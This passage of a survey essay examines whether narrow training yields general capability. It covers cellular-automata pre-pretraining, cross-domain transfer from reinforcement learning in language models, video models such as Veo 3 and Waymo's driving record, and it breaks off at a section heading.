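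Raventós and colleagues' main network switched from relying on the tasks it knew to handling new ones somewhere between 16,384 (2¹⁴) and 32,768 (2¹⁵) training tasks. Below that threshold, more data on the same tasks made it rely more on those tasks, while above it the extra data made it better at new tasks, even though this meant doing slightly worse than possible on its training tasks. A smaller network switched at about 2,900 tasks.

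A network may learn a general method because it lacks the capacity to memorise every task. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue instead that a network generalises when it learns the general method faster than it memorises the tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for both causes, each with its own threshold.

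It is uncertain how far this explains Evo 2. The small networks were trained on examples paired with their answers, but DNA doesn't come in that form, and nobody knows how many "tasks" a genome contains. Breslow and colleagues regard the two kinds of in-context learning as distinct, partly because networks trained on explicit examples tend to fail on kinds of rules they weren't trained on. Training two versions of Evo 2 on equal amounts of DNA, one from a few species and the other from many, would test the explanation more directly.

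### Cellular automata before language

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change in steps, each according to the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network determines the change. Cellular automata can provide a new rule for every training sequence, whereas a chess network can store the rules of ordinary chess in its weights because they are the same in every game.

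In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first posted in March 2026, Lee, Han and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells in ten colours. For each sequence, they gave the small network new random weights, started the grid from random colours and let it change step by step. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too predictable. Each block of four cells became one of 10,000 (10⁴) possible tokens.

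A transformer then learned to predict the next token. Since every sequence had its own rule, the transformer had to infer the rule from the earlier grids in that sequence. It trained on 164 million tokens, enough for about 160,000 sequences at the length used for the 1.6-billion-weight model. The researchers then replaced the parts of the transformer tied to particular tokens, kept the rest, and trained it on ordinary text. The stage before training on text is called pre-pretraining.

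They measured the benefit by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 14 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Pre-pretraining on automata lowered the perplexity of the model with 1.6 billion weights on web text from 14.66 to 13.82, or 5.7%. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by only 2.2%, from 2.685 to 2.626.

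A first stage of training on automata worked better than one on ordinary web text, which gave a perplexity of 14.69, no better than having no first stage. Training on automata first also lowered perplexity by 4% to 5% on mathematical text and computer code. The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but did not improve with one.

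### The dispute over pre-pretraining

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and two colleagues, October 2026) questioned whether the extra stage was worthwhile. The team repeated one of the automata experiments with a model of 400 million weights, and automata training improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed the random starting values of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The original code drew these values with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing it to 0.02 improved the model without automata training by 9.0%, and automata training then gave no further benefit.

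Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out an explanation of this kind. They tested two other ways of setting the initial weights without automata training, and neither recovered more than a small part of the gain. But they did not test the change in embedding scale that Stern and colleagues made. Stern and colleagues did not search for the best amount of automata data with the new starting weights in this test. Their result suggests that much of the reported gain came from a weak baseline, but it does not rule out a smaller gain from automata training.

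They next compared methods at equal total computation, which is a harder test for pre-pretraining because the automata take computation away from language. They also tested k-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. Neither kind of data beat training on language alone at predicting text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text was better than spending part of the computation on automata or brackets. A model with 881 million weights that trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing from spending the first 1% of training on automata or brackets.

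Pre-pretraining helped in one situation, when Stern and colleagues added it on top of the language training for models that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. It improved these models even with the best starting weights the researchers found, but the advantage had disappeared by one billion tokens. The networks had therefore learned something useful for language from the non-linguistic data, though they could also learn it from enough ordinary text.

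The models' error on automata and brackets began to rise as soon as language training started. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this, but any improvement in predicting text was small and uncertain. A model that gets worse at predicting automata might still retain a general procedure it learned from them. However, when models were trained on computer code first, their error on code rose in the same way, even though code shares many words with ordinary text.

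*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) had reported more favourable results a month earlier, with gains in models with up to 7 billion weights. The researchers mainly used brackets for the first stage of training, and measured success by the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense. The average rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of model size and training text. A first stage of the same length on ordinary text made little difference, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the gain.

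These results don't directly contradict the others, because Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, not their test scores. Stern and colleagues also say that the larger study used only one method of setting the starting weights, so its gains might shrink with a better one. Most of the larger study's results came from a single run, and Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar found in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) that gains from brackets depend heavily on the set-up and the random seed. They did find stable gains in most of the languages they studied, but only for small models with one particular way of dividing text into tokens.

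### General learning procedures and knowledge of the world

Lee and colleagues investigated what the networks learn from pre-pretraining by resetting parts of their models between the two stages. A transformer has attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens, and other layers that process each token separately. Resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit. For web text, keeping what the other layers had learned from automata was harmful, probably because it was specific to automata.

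Attention layers can contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many induction heads in automata-trained models as in models with random weights. Models trained on text also develop them, so neither automata nor language is necessary. The bracket experiments suggest that models learn a similar procedure. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that scores rose only when the first-stage data made models better at retrieving information from much earlier in a text. Better grammar did not reliably go with better scores.

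A procedure for finding and reusing patterns applies to many subjects, but it can only use information in the input or the weights. Lee and colleagues trained a model only on automata, then tested it on web text in which each piece of text was replaced by a substitute token. Its predictions improved slightly at first, but the benefit faded as the automata training continued. To reach a perplexity of 13.82, the model with 1.6 billion weights needed about 9 billion tokens of text, more than 50 times the amount of its automata data.

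For a related reason, Breslow and colleagues left out tasks such as matching countries with their capitals. Examples can show a model that it should answer with a capital, but it can't work out the capital of Peru from 128 other countries and their capitals. A language model can supply the name if its training text covered Peru, while nothing in DNA would have taught it to Evo 2. General capability has to cover many fields, but Evo 2 has shown quick learning only on short symbolic rules and one classification of DNA. A user could in principle put missing facts into the input, but Evo 2 would first have to learn the language they were written in.

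## Reinforcement learning on one subject, starting from a broad language model

Unlike Evo 2, a language model has already learned about law and many other subjects in pretraining before it starts RL on mathematics. If its answers to legal questions then improve, it may have learned to reason better in general, or only to make better use of what it already knew.

### RL on problems with checkable answers

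This kind of RL needs problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
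3. Each answer gets a score, called its advantage: A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

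The starting model has to get some answers right by itself. AlphaZero could begin with random weights because even random play produces winners and losers, but a language model with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. All the models in this section, including OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3, had broad pretraining before reinforcement learning.

### The transferability index

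In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion weights, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL, rewarding correct final answers. They trained others with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. A larger model wrote these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

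They then tested the models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning, and on tasks that need little reasoning. For each group of tests g, they calculated the average relative gain:

ΔR_g = (1/n_g) · Σ (new score − base score) / base score

where n_g is the number of tests in the group. The transferability index compares this with the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 · ΔR_g / ΔR_math

An index of 100 means that the relative gain was as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means that performance fell. These are the scores of the RL model:

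| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| **Average, mathematics** | | | **176%** |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
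| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |
| **Average, other reasoning** | | | **148%** |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |
| **Average, little reasoning** | | | **52%** |

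The index for other reasoning tasks is 147.6/175.9 = 83.9%, although the paper reports 79.6. For tasks that need little reasoning, it is 51.6/175.9 = 29.3%, which matches the paper.

Each result depends heavily on one test with a low starting score. Without the planning test, the first index falls to 15%, and without CoQA, the second falls to 5%. The planning questions were multiple choice, and the original model scored 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing if there were nine or fewer options. It probably failed to give answers in the required format, so much of the 511% gain may not reflect better planning.

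The index is also a poor way to rank training methods. One supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, mainly because it improved so little at mathematics. The formula gives 85.7 for the other supervised model, which was trained on solutions with long reasoning. That is slightly higher than the RL model's index.

The difference is clearer in the separate scores. The supervised model with long reasoning fell from 29.7 to 21.9 in programming, from 69.2 to 42.3 in following instructions and from 35.7 to 2.3 in spotting invented facts, while the RL model improved on all three.

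### Why RL did less damage than supervised fine-tuning

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. They measured this by the KL divergence between the old and new models' next-token probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. On the instruction test, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for one of the supervised models. In a request for a resignation email, RL changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the answer, compared with 158 for supervised fine-tuning. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for checking a calculation but not for writing this kind of email.

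RL trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly shifts probability towards text the model was already fairly likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy another model's text, including habits of style that have little to do with getting the answer right. RL changed the model less, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original.

However, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning. This difference could account for some of the damage. Repeating the supervised run at several lower rates would show how much.

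The pattern also appears in models released by other developers and trained with various data and settings. All nine supervised models in the comparison had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. For other kinds of reasoning, eight of the nine supervised models improved too.

### Mathematics gains from almost any subject

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared more subjects. Their collection, Guru, has problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time.

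Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose readily after training on other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model trained on that subject. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three subjects much more thoroughly. Even in those three, training on other subjects raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

Harder training problems could make transfer worse. Replacing a mixture of mathematics problems with mainly difficult ones raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1.

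Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar imbalance with Qwen3-4B-Base. RL on logic puzzles raised the model's MATH500 score by 24.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from RL on mathematics. But RL on mathematics raised its logic score only from 21% to 30%, while RL on logic raised it to 98%.

Mathematics training also raised the model's science score, from 10.7% to 19.6%. But each science question had four options, so both scores were below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may simply have learned to give a valid answer more often.

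Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in succession. Training on mathematics after science lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, but training on mathematics first and then science gave a science score of 40.8%. Science training lowered logic scores in either order. When the team mixed mathematics, science and logic problems, the model scored higher on science and logic than models trained on either alone, though slightly lower on mathematics. The subjects were therefore compatible, and some of the negative transfer came from the order of training.

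### Studies that found little transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It compared 18 released RL models with the models their developers started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the RL covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Individual results varied widely. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training fields, and two versions of the same programming model changed by −23 and +24 points.

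The released models differed in many ways, so the team also trained three copies of one model with the same configuration, each on 40,000 problems from a different field: mathematics, programming, or knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Overall, none improved significantly outside its own field. The copy trained on mathematics got better at programming but worse at the knowledge-based tests. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved at mathematics but got worse in its own field.

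Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-based reasoning includes the skills that mathematics needs. A simpler explanation is that mathematics scores rise after almost any RL, as they did for Yang and colleagues.

The choice of starting model may explain part of the conflict with Huan's results. The three copies started from a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so RL may have had less ability left to bring out. When the team repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model that had not learned in this way, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. The gain was small but statistically significant, though the team counts the run as further evidence of poor transfer.

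In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average on two programming tests from 67.5% to 60.6%.

The separate tests complicate both results. On programming, the HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while the MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests use short programs, but the MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. The model may have become worse at handling prompts with worked examples while remaining good at programming.

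Most of the puzzle gain came from logic grids, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, jobs and so on. The base model scored 0.3% on them before training and 21.5% after training on mathematics. Training on programming instead raised the score to 31.2%. A version of the same model that had learned to follow instructions already scored 31.5%, and training it on mathematics lowered its score slightly. Much of the base model's gain therefore probably came from learning to present an answer properly.

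The other puzzles, about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, give better evidence of transfer. Mathematics training raised scores on them from 17.9% to 26.7% for the base model and from 10.1% to 25.0% for the version trained to follow instructions.

### Puzzles, games and chess

Developers have more control over the training data when a program generates the puzzles, because they can produce as many as they like at any difficulty. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of these puzzles at a time. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, even though the model hardly improved at games.

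The model never became skilled at the games, so it had no such skill to transfer. The games training may have taught it something more basic, such as working through a problem carefully or finishing in the required format, which had its own reward. The losses elsewhere were small, at 2.3 points or less.

A language model trained on chess can attempt an algebra problem, which a chess-only network like KinGPT can't do. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on text about chess, then on reasoning from games between language models, and finally with RL, using the chess engine Stockfish to score its moves. When the model had a list of legal moves to choose from, its rating on the paper's scale rose from 1335 to 1612 after the supervised stages and to 1776 after RL.

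The chess-trained model also improved at programming, competition mathematics and logic grids, and did about as well as before on other tests. On one grid with four houses, the original model's answer broke two clues, while the chess-trained one set out its deductions in steps, noticed a mistake and checked the final answer. On a harder grid with six houses, the chess-trained model kept reasoning from an error until it ran out of space.

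RL on chess may not have caused these gains. Liu and colleagues found that models also improved at logic grids when supervised chess training was followed by RL on mathematics or programming instead. The supervised data contained written reasoning from other language models, some probably much stronger, and learning to imitate their careful explanations could help with many kinds of problems. Supervised chess training also lowered some programming scores. The model's broad pretraining, the imitation and the chess itself could all have contributed, and a run with RL on chess alone would help separate their effects.

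Training on visual puzzles can cause clearer losses. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on one category of visual problem at a time. Geometry training raised its geometry score from 5.3 to 11.9 but lowered its score on other puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1. Many geometry problems required a single measurement, so the model may have learned to answer immediately even when a problem required several steps. Its scores on logic and visual patterns still improved after geometry training.

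Meng and colleagues conclude that categories with more varied skills transfer more broadly. Their measure adds up a category's gains on all six sets of tests, including its own. Cognition, which covers tasks such as rotating objects mentally, scores highest. If each category's gains on its own tests are excluded, cognition drops to fifth of six and algorithms come first. Geometry comes last either way.

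They also trained the model on single games. After learning FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid safely, it got worse at the number puzzle 2048 but better at Minesweeper and the box-pushing game Sokoban.

### Changes by subject and starting model

Each change in the table below compares a model before and after training on the source subject. Changes are in percentage points unless described in words.

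| Source subject | Target subject | Base model | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming | Qwen3-14B-Base | +10.9 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Following instructions | Qwen3-14B-Base | +0.8 | Huan and colleagues |
| Any of the other five | Logic, simulation, tables | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | little gain | Cheng and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −1.8 | Hu and colleagues |
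| Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | +15.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | −6.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Programming | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | −5.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Programming | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.0 | Li and colleagues |
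| Science | Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | +20.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Science | Logic | Qwen3-4B-Base | +3.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Algorithms | Algebra | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +29.1 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Algebra | Abstract patterns (ARC) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −2.3 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Chess, with supervised stages | Programming, mathematics, logic | Qwen3-8B | improved | Liu and colleagues |
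| Geometry | Other visual puzzles | probably Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.4 | Meng and colleagues |

Training on the same subject can help one model and harm another. Training on programming lowered the mathematics score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B but raised the score of the version trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues found that after the programming training, the base version often formatted its answers inconsistently, so the checker could not find them.

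Most of these models belong to the Qwen family, and none has more than 32 billion weights. Much larger models may transfer more, or may have less to gain because their developers have already trained them on many subjects.

### New skills, or skills from pretraining

One explanation for transfer is that RL teaches new general skills, such as planning a solution or checking for contradictions. Another is that the model learned those skills in pretraining and RL makes it use them more often.

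Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, the base model's average is 1 − 0.95^64 = 96%, while the RL model's is 50%. RL has made the model more reliable on one problem without enabling it to solve anything new.

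Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work by Yue and others, which found that RL gave no advantage when models had many attempts at each problem. Cheng's group saw the same pattern on AIME 2024 with their 7-billion-weight model trained on all six subjects. Its base model caught up at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On logic grids, both trained models solved more problems than their base models even with many attempts, which suggests that they had learned something new. But pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, depends on the settings used to generate answers, so it can't establish an exact limit on what a base model can do.

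The gains across subjects mostly fit the second explanation. They were largest in mathematics, which pretraining had probably covered well, and often didn't depend much on the training subject. According to Cheng and colleagues, other researchers improved mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models, even with random or deliberately wrong rewards, which contain no useful information about how to solve the problems. In Reasoning Gym, training on generated mathematics raised a Qwen model's score on an independent mathematics test by 9.7 points but a Llama model's by only 1.1, which also suggests that the starting model matters a lot.

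The best evidence for new skills comes mainly from subjects the models had trained on. Logic training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on logic problems from 21% to 98%, and the Guru models had trained on logic grids before the pass@k test. The rise in geometry scores after training on algorithms is a possible exception, because the original model scored less than 1%, but a model can also score low because it isn't using an ability it has. So both explanations may be partly right. RL may teach new skills in the subject it covers and bring out existing ones elsewhere.

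A clearer test would start with a model pretrained only on mathematical text, which none of these studies used. Researchers could train one copy with RL on mathematics and another on more mathematical text, using the same amount of computation for each, then train both on legal documents. Pretraining would have given neither copy any legal skills for RL to bring out. If the RL copy needed much less legal text to reach the same level of legal skill, RL would have taught it something useful outside mathematics. If both needed the same amount, the gains in the studies above would more probably depend on broad pretraining.

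A model trained only on mathematics might struggle to read legal English at all, so a less extreme experiment could remove one field from otherwise broad pretraining data, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Researchers would give the filtered model and an unfiltered one the same RL on mathematics, then ask both medical questions with the necessary facts in the prompt. They would also train copies with random rewards, or with rewards only for the correct format, to measure how much of any improvement came from solving mathematics problems. If the filtered model improved as much as the unfiltered one, and clearly more than those copies, its gain could not have come from medical skills learned in pretraining. It could still have come from reasoning skills learned from other text, so the mathematics-only model would remain the stricter test.

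## Text, video and driving: tasks that may force a model to learn about the wider world

Training on chess alone teaches a network little about the wider world, but training on some other single tasks may teach it more. A model may need knowledge from many fields to do well at translating a novel, predicting the next word of a news story or driving across a city.

### "AI-complete" problems

In the 1980s, researchers began to describe some tasks as AI-complete. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, a group of hard problems in computer science. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others, because there are known ways to rewrite each as any other. Similarly, solving an AI-complete problem would require solving the rest of AI. Researchers have suggested computer vision, translation and driving as examples, among others.

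The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already made this argument about translation in 1960. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a program would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge to translate well.

Computer translation is now routine, and networks that do nothing else, such as the bilingual specialists that Tran and colleagues built, can be good at it. This doesn't quite refute Bar-Hillel, because the training data were broad even though the task was narrow. Translated sentences cover politics, sport, medicine and much else, and a network can learn from them what fits inside a pen.

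The term also combines the claim that a task requires broad knowledge with the claim that a system able to do the task could do everything else too, as with NP-complete problems. The second claim comes closest to being true of text prediction, because people can write almost any question as text. To find 17 × 23, a user types "17 × 23 =" and lets the model continue. Nobody can put a legal question to a driving system this way, however much it has learned about roads. Nobody has proved either claim for any real task, because there is no formal definition of all the problems in AI.

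### What the next word can depend on

The case for text prediction is that a model can't predict text accurately without modelling what the text describes. For example:

> Ana had twelve glasses and ten guests. She dropped the tray and four glasses broke, so she asked her neighbour to lend her …

The next word is probably "two". Working this out takes some physics (nobody can drink from a broken glass), some understanding of motive (a host wants a glass for every guest) and some arithmetic (12 − 4 = 8, and 10 − 8 = 2). If five glasses had broken, the next word would be "three", though only one word of the passage would have changed.

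Training rewards a network only slightly for getting this right. Suppose one network has learned only that a small number comes next, and gives each of the words from "one" to "five" a probability of 20%. Its loss on the correct word is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Another network does the arithmetic and gives "two" a probability of 90%, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If one word in 10,000 depends on a calculation like this, the second network's average loss is lower by 1.50/10,000 = 0.00015. The average loss of the largest model in Lee and colleagues' automata experiments was about 2.6, so a network can gain far more at first by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. This may partly explain why small language models write fluently but can't add.

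Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a more systematic version of the argument. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment behaves, which a system can use to make predictions. Text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so the same training objective can teach different things depending on which part comes last:

- "She let go of the glass and it **fell**" teaches what an action causes.
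- "The glass was in pieces because she had **dropped** it" teaches how to infer an action from its result.
- "To loosen the lid, he ran it under hot **water**" teaches which action to choose for a goal.

The best possible predictor would need this knowledge, but a real network may stop well short of that. It may also get many words right by association, since "glass" and "broke" often occur together. And a predictor learns what people write, including their mistakes and fiction.

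### GPT-2 and GPT-3: a narrow objective with broad data

OpenAI's early language models gave the argument its first strong support. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned to predict the next token on about 8 million web pages. Its developers then tested it on tasks they had not trained it for. On questions about a passage of text, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four systems trained on that test's 127,000 example answers. People scored about 89. GPT-2 could also translate a little from French, with a BLEU score of 11.5. Its developers had tried to remove pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in the training data. The best systems that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5.

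GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and did much better, especially with a few examples in the prompt. It solved every two-digit addition problem, about 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights solved about half of the two-digit problems. When the developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of its answers.

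These results show that a narrow objective can produce broad ability when the training data is broad. The web pages covered cookery, law, football and thousands of other subjects, so the results are not evidence that narrow training can do the same. Next-token prediction on narrow data produces much narrower models, such as the chess network KinGPT and the DNA model Evo 2. Rathi and Radford came close to a controlled test of this. They kept the objective but filtered out medical text, and their models were poor at medicine.

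Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that GPT-3 scored well below fine-tuned models on many tasks, but that general language models later replaced most of these specialist models. They expect the same to happen in computer vision.

### Veo 3 as a general vision model

Predicting video might teach a network about the physical world the way predicting text teaches it about the subjects people write about. To make a convincing video of a ball rolling off a table, a model has to represent the ball's shape, its movement and where it will land.

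Wiedemer's team at Google DeepMind tested this with Veo 3, the company's 2025 video generator. They gave it an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for instance, they told it to turn every edge into a black outline and let the objects fade away. They call this zero-shot use because the model gets an instruction but no examples of the task and no extra training.

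The study used 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 came from an informal survey of 62 tasks with 12 attempts at each, and the other 17,640 came from measured tests of seven tasks. These are some of the success rates from the survey:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 92% |
| Pack the objects that fit into a backpack | 75% |
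| Complete a 4-by-4 Sudoku | 67% |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 50% |
| Light a Bunsen burner and show its effect on a material | 25% |
| Guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Colour a black-and-white photograph | 8% |

The researchers judged these videos themselves and took any success rate above zero to suggest that the model had the ability. That is a generous standard, since 8% means one success in 12 attempts, and the range of tasks is more impressive than the model's reliability on them.

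Most of the measured tests allowed ten attempts per problem and counted the best, which also makes the results look stronger. In one test, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture, and the researchers checked the number of animals in the last frame. Veo 3 got the number right in up to 93% of cases. But the pictures showed between one and nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number in 1 − (8/9)^10 = 69% of cases. On mazes of 5 by 5 squares, Veo 3 reached 78% with ten attempts and its predecessor, Veo 2, reached 14%. A model with only a 14% chance of solving each maze on a single attempt would also reach 78% with ten, because 1 − 0.86^10 = 0.78. Veo 3 was clearly much better than Veo 2 after about half a year, but a user who made only one attempt would often get a wrong answer.

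Specialists were still ahead at perception. On edge detection, where a perfect score is 1, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with its best attempt and the leading specialist scored 0.90. Some of the edges counted as Veo 3's errors were real details, such as leaves and tyre treads, that the people who labelled the test images had left out. At separating the objects in a picture, Veo 3 scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana but below a specialist called SAM 2. Veo 3 did better when asked for a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video.

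### Failures, and help from language models

The failures suggest that Veo 3's knowledge of physics was patchy. In its videos, a falling glass landed without breaking and then stood itself upright. A golf ball went through the neck of a vase too narrow for it, and two colliding objects paused on contact before an invisible force pushed them together. The model also failed to tie a knot, fold a T-shirt or find the word "cheat" in a grid of letters. On visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object, it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, because it usually turned the object about the wrong axis.

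Wiedemer and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt might bring out more ability. Their tests support this. When the model had to complete a symmetrical pattern of random colours, its success rate with one attempt ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the wording. A better prompt might also fix some of the physics errors, but sensitivity to wording is a weakness in a model meant to replace dependable specialists. Veo 3 is also more than a year old, so its failures are a poor guide to what newer video models can do.

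Google's Veo 3 doesn't show what a network can learn from video alone, because a language model rewrites each instruction before the video generator receives it. The researchers think the Sudoku solutions probably came from the language model. To check some other tasks, they gave the original images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that can also process images. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task, so the video generator seems to have contributed to Veo 3's success on those. When Gemini received the mazes as text, it beat Veo 3 on small ones but fell behind on larger ones.

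The training also included language. According to Google's documentation, the training videos had written captions, which Gemini models helped to produce. A video model needs some link between words and images to follow a written instruction. The videos also cover a huge range of subjects, as GPT-3's web pages do. A better test of narrow training would use video from a single setting, such as uncaptioned film from car cameras, and then measure how quickly the network learned about kitchens or tools.

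### Driving on city streets

Most driving is routine, but sometimes a driver has to work out what a police officer's wave means, or why everyone ahead has stopped. In 2021, Tesla's Elon Musk said self-driving cars would require solving a large part of real-world AI.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

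Waymo made this comparison itself, and the human figure is partly an estimate. It comes from police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes according to the US road safety regulator, so Waymo raised it to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

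This record is good evidence against the strongest form of the old claim. A system that nobody uses to write essays or diagnose illnesses can drive on ordinary city streets more safely than people do. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation, so the record doesn't show that the software can handle everything a human driver might meet.

### Construction zones and a police traffic break

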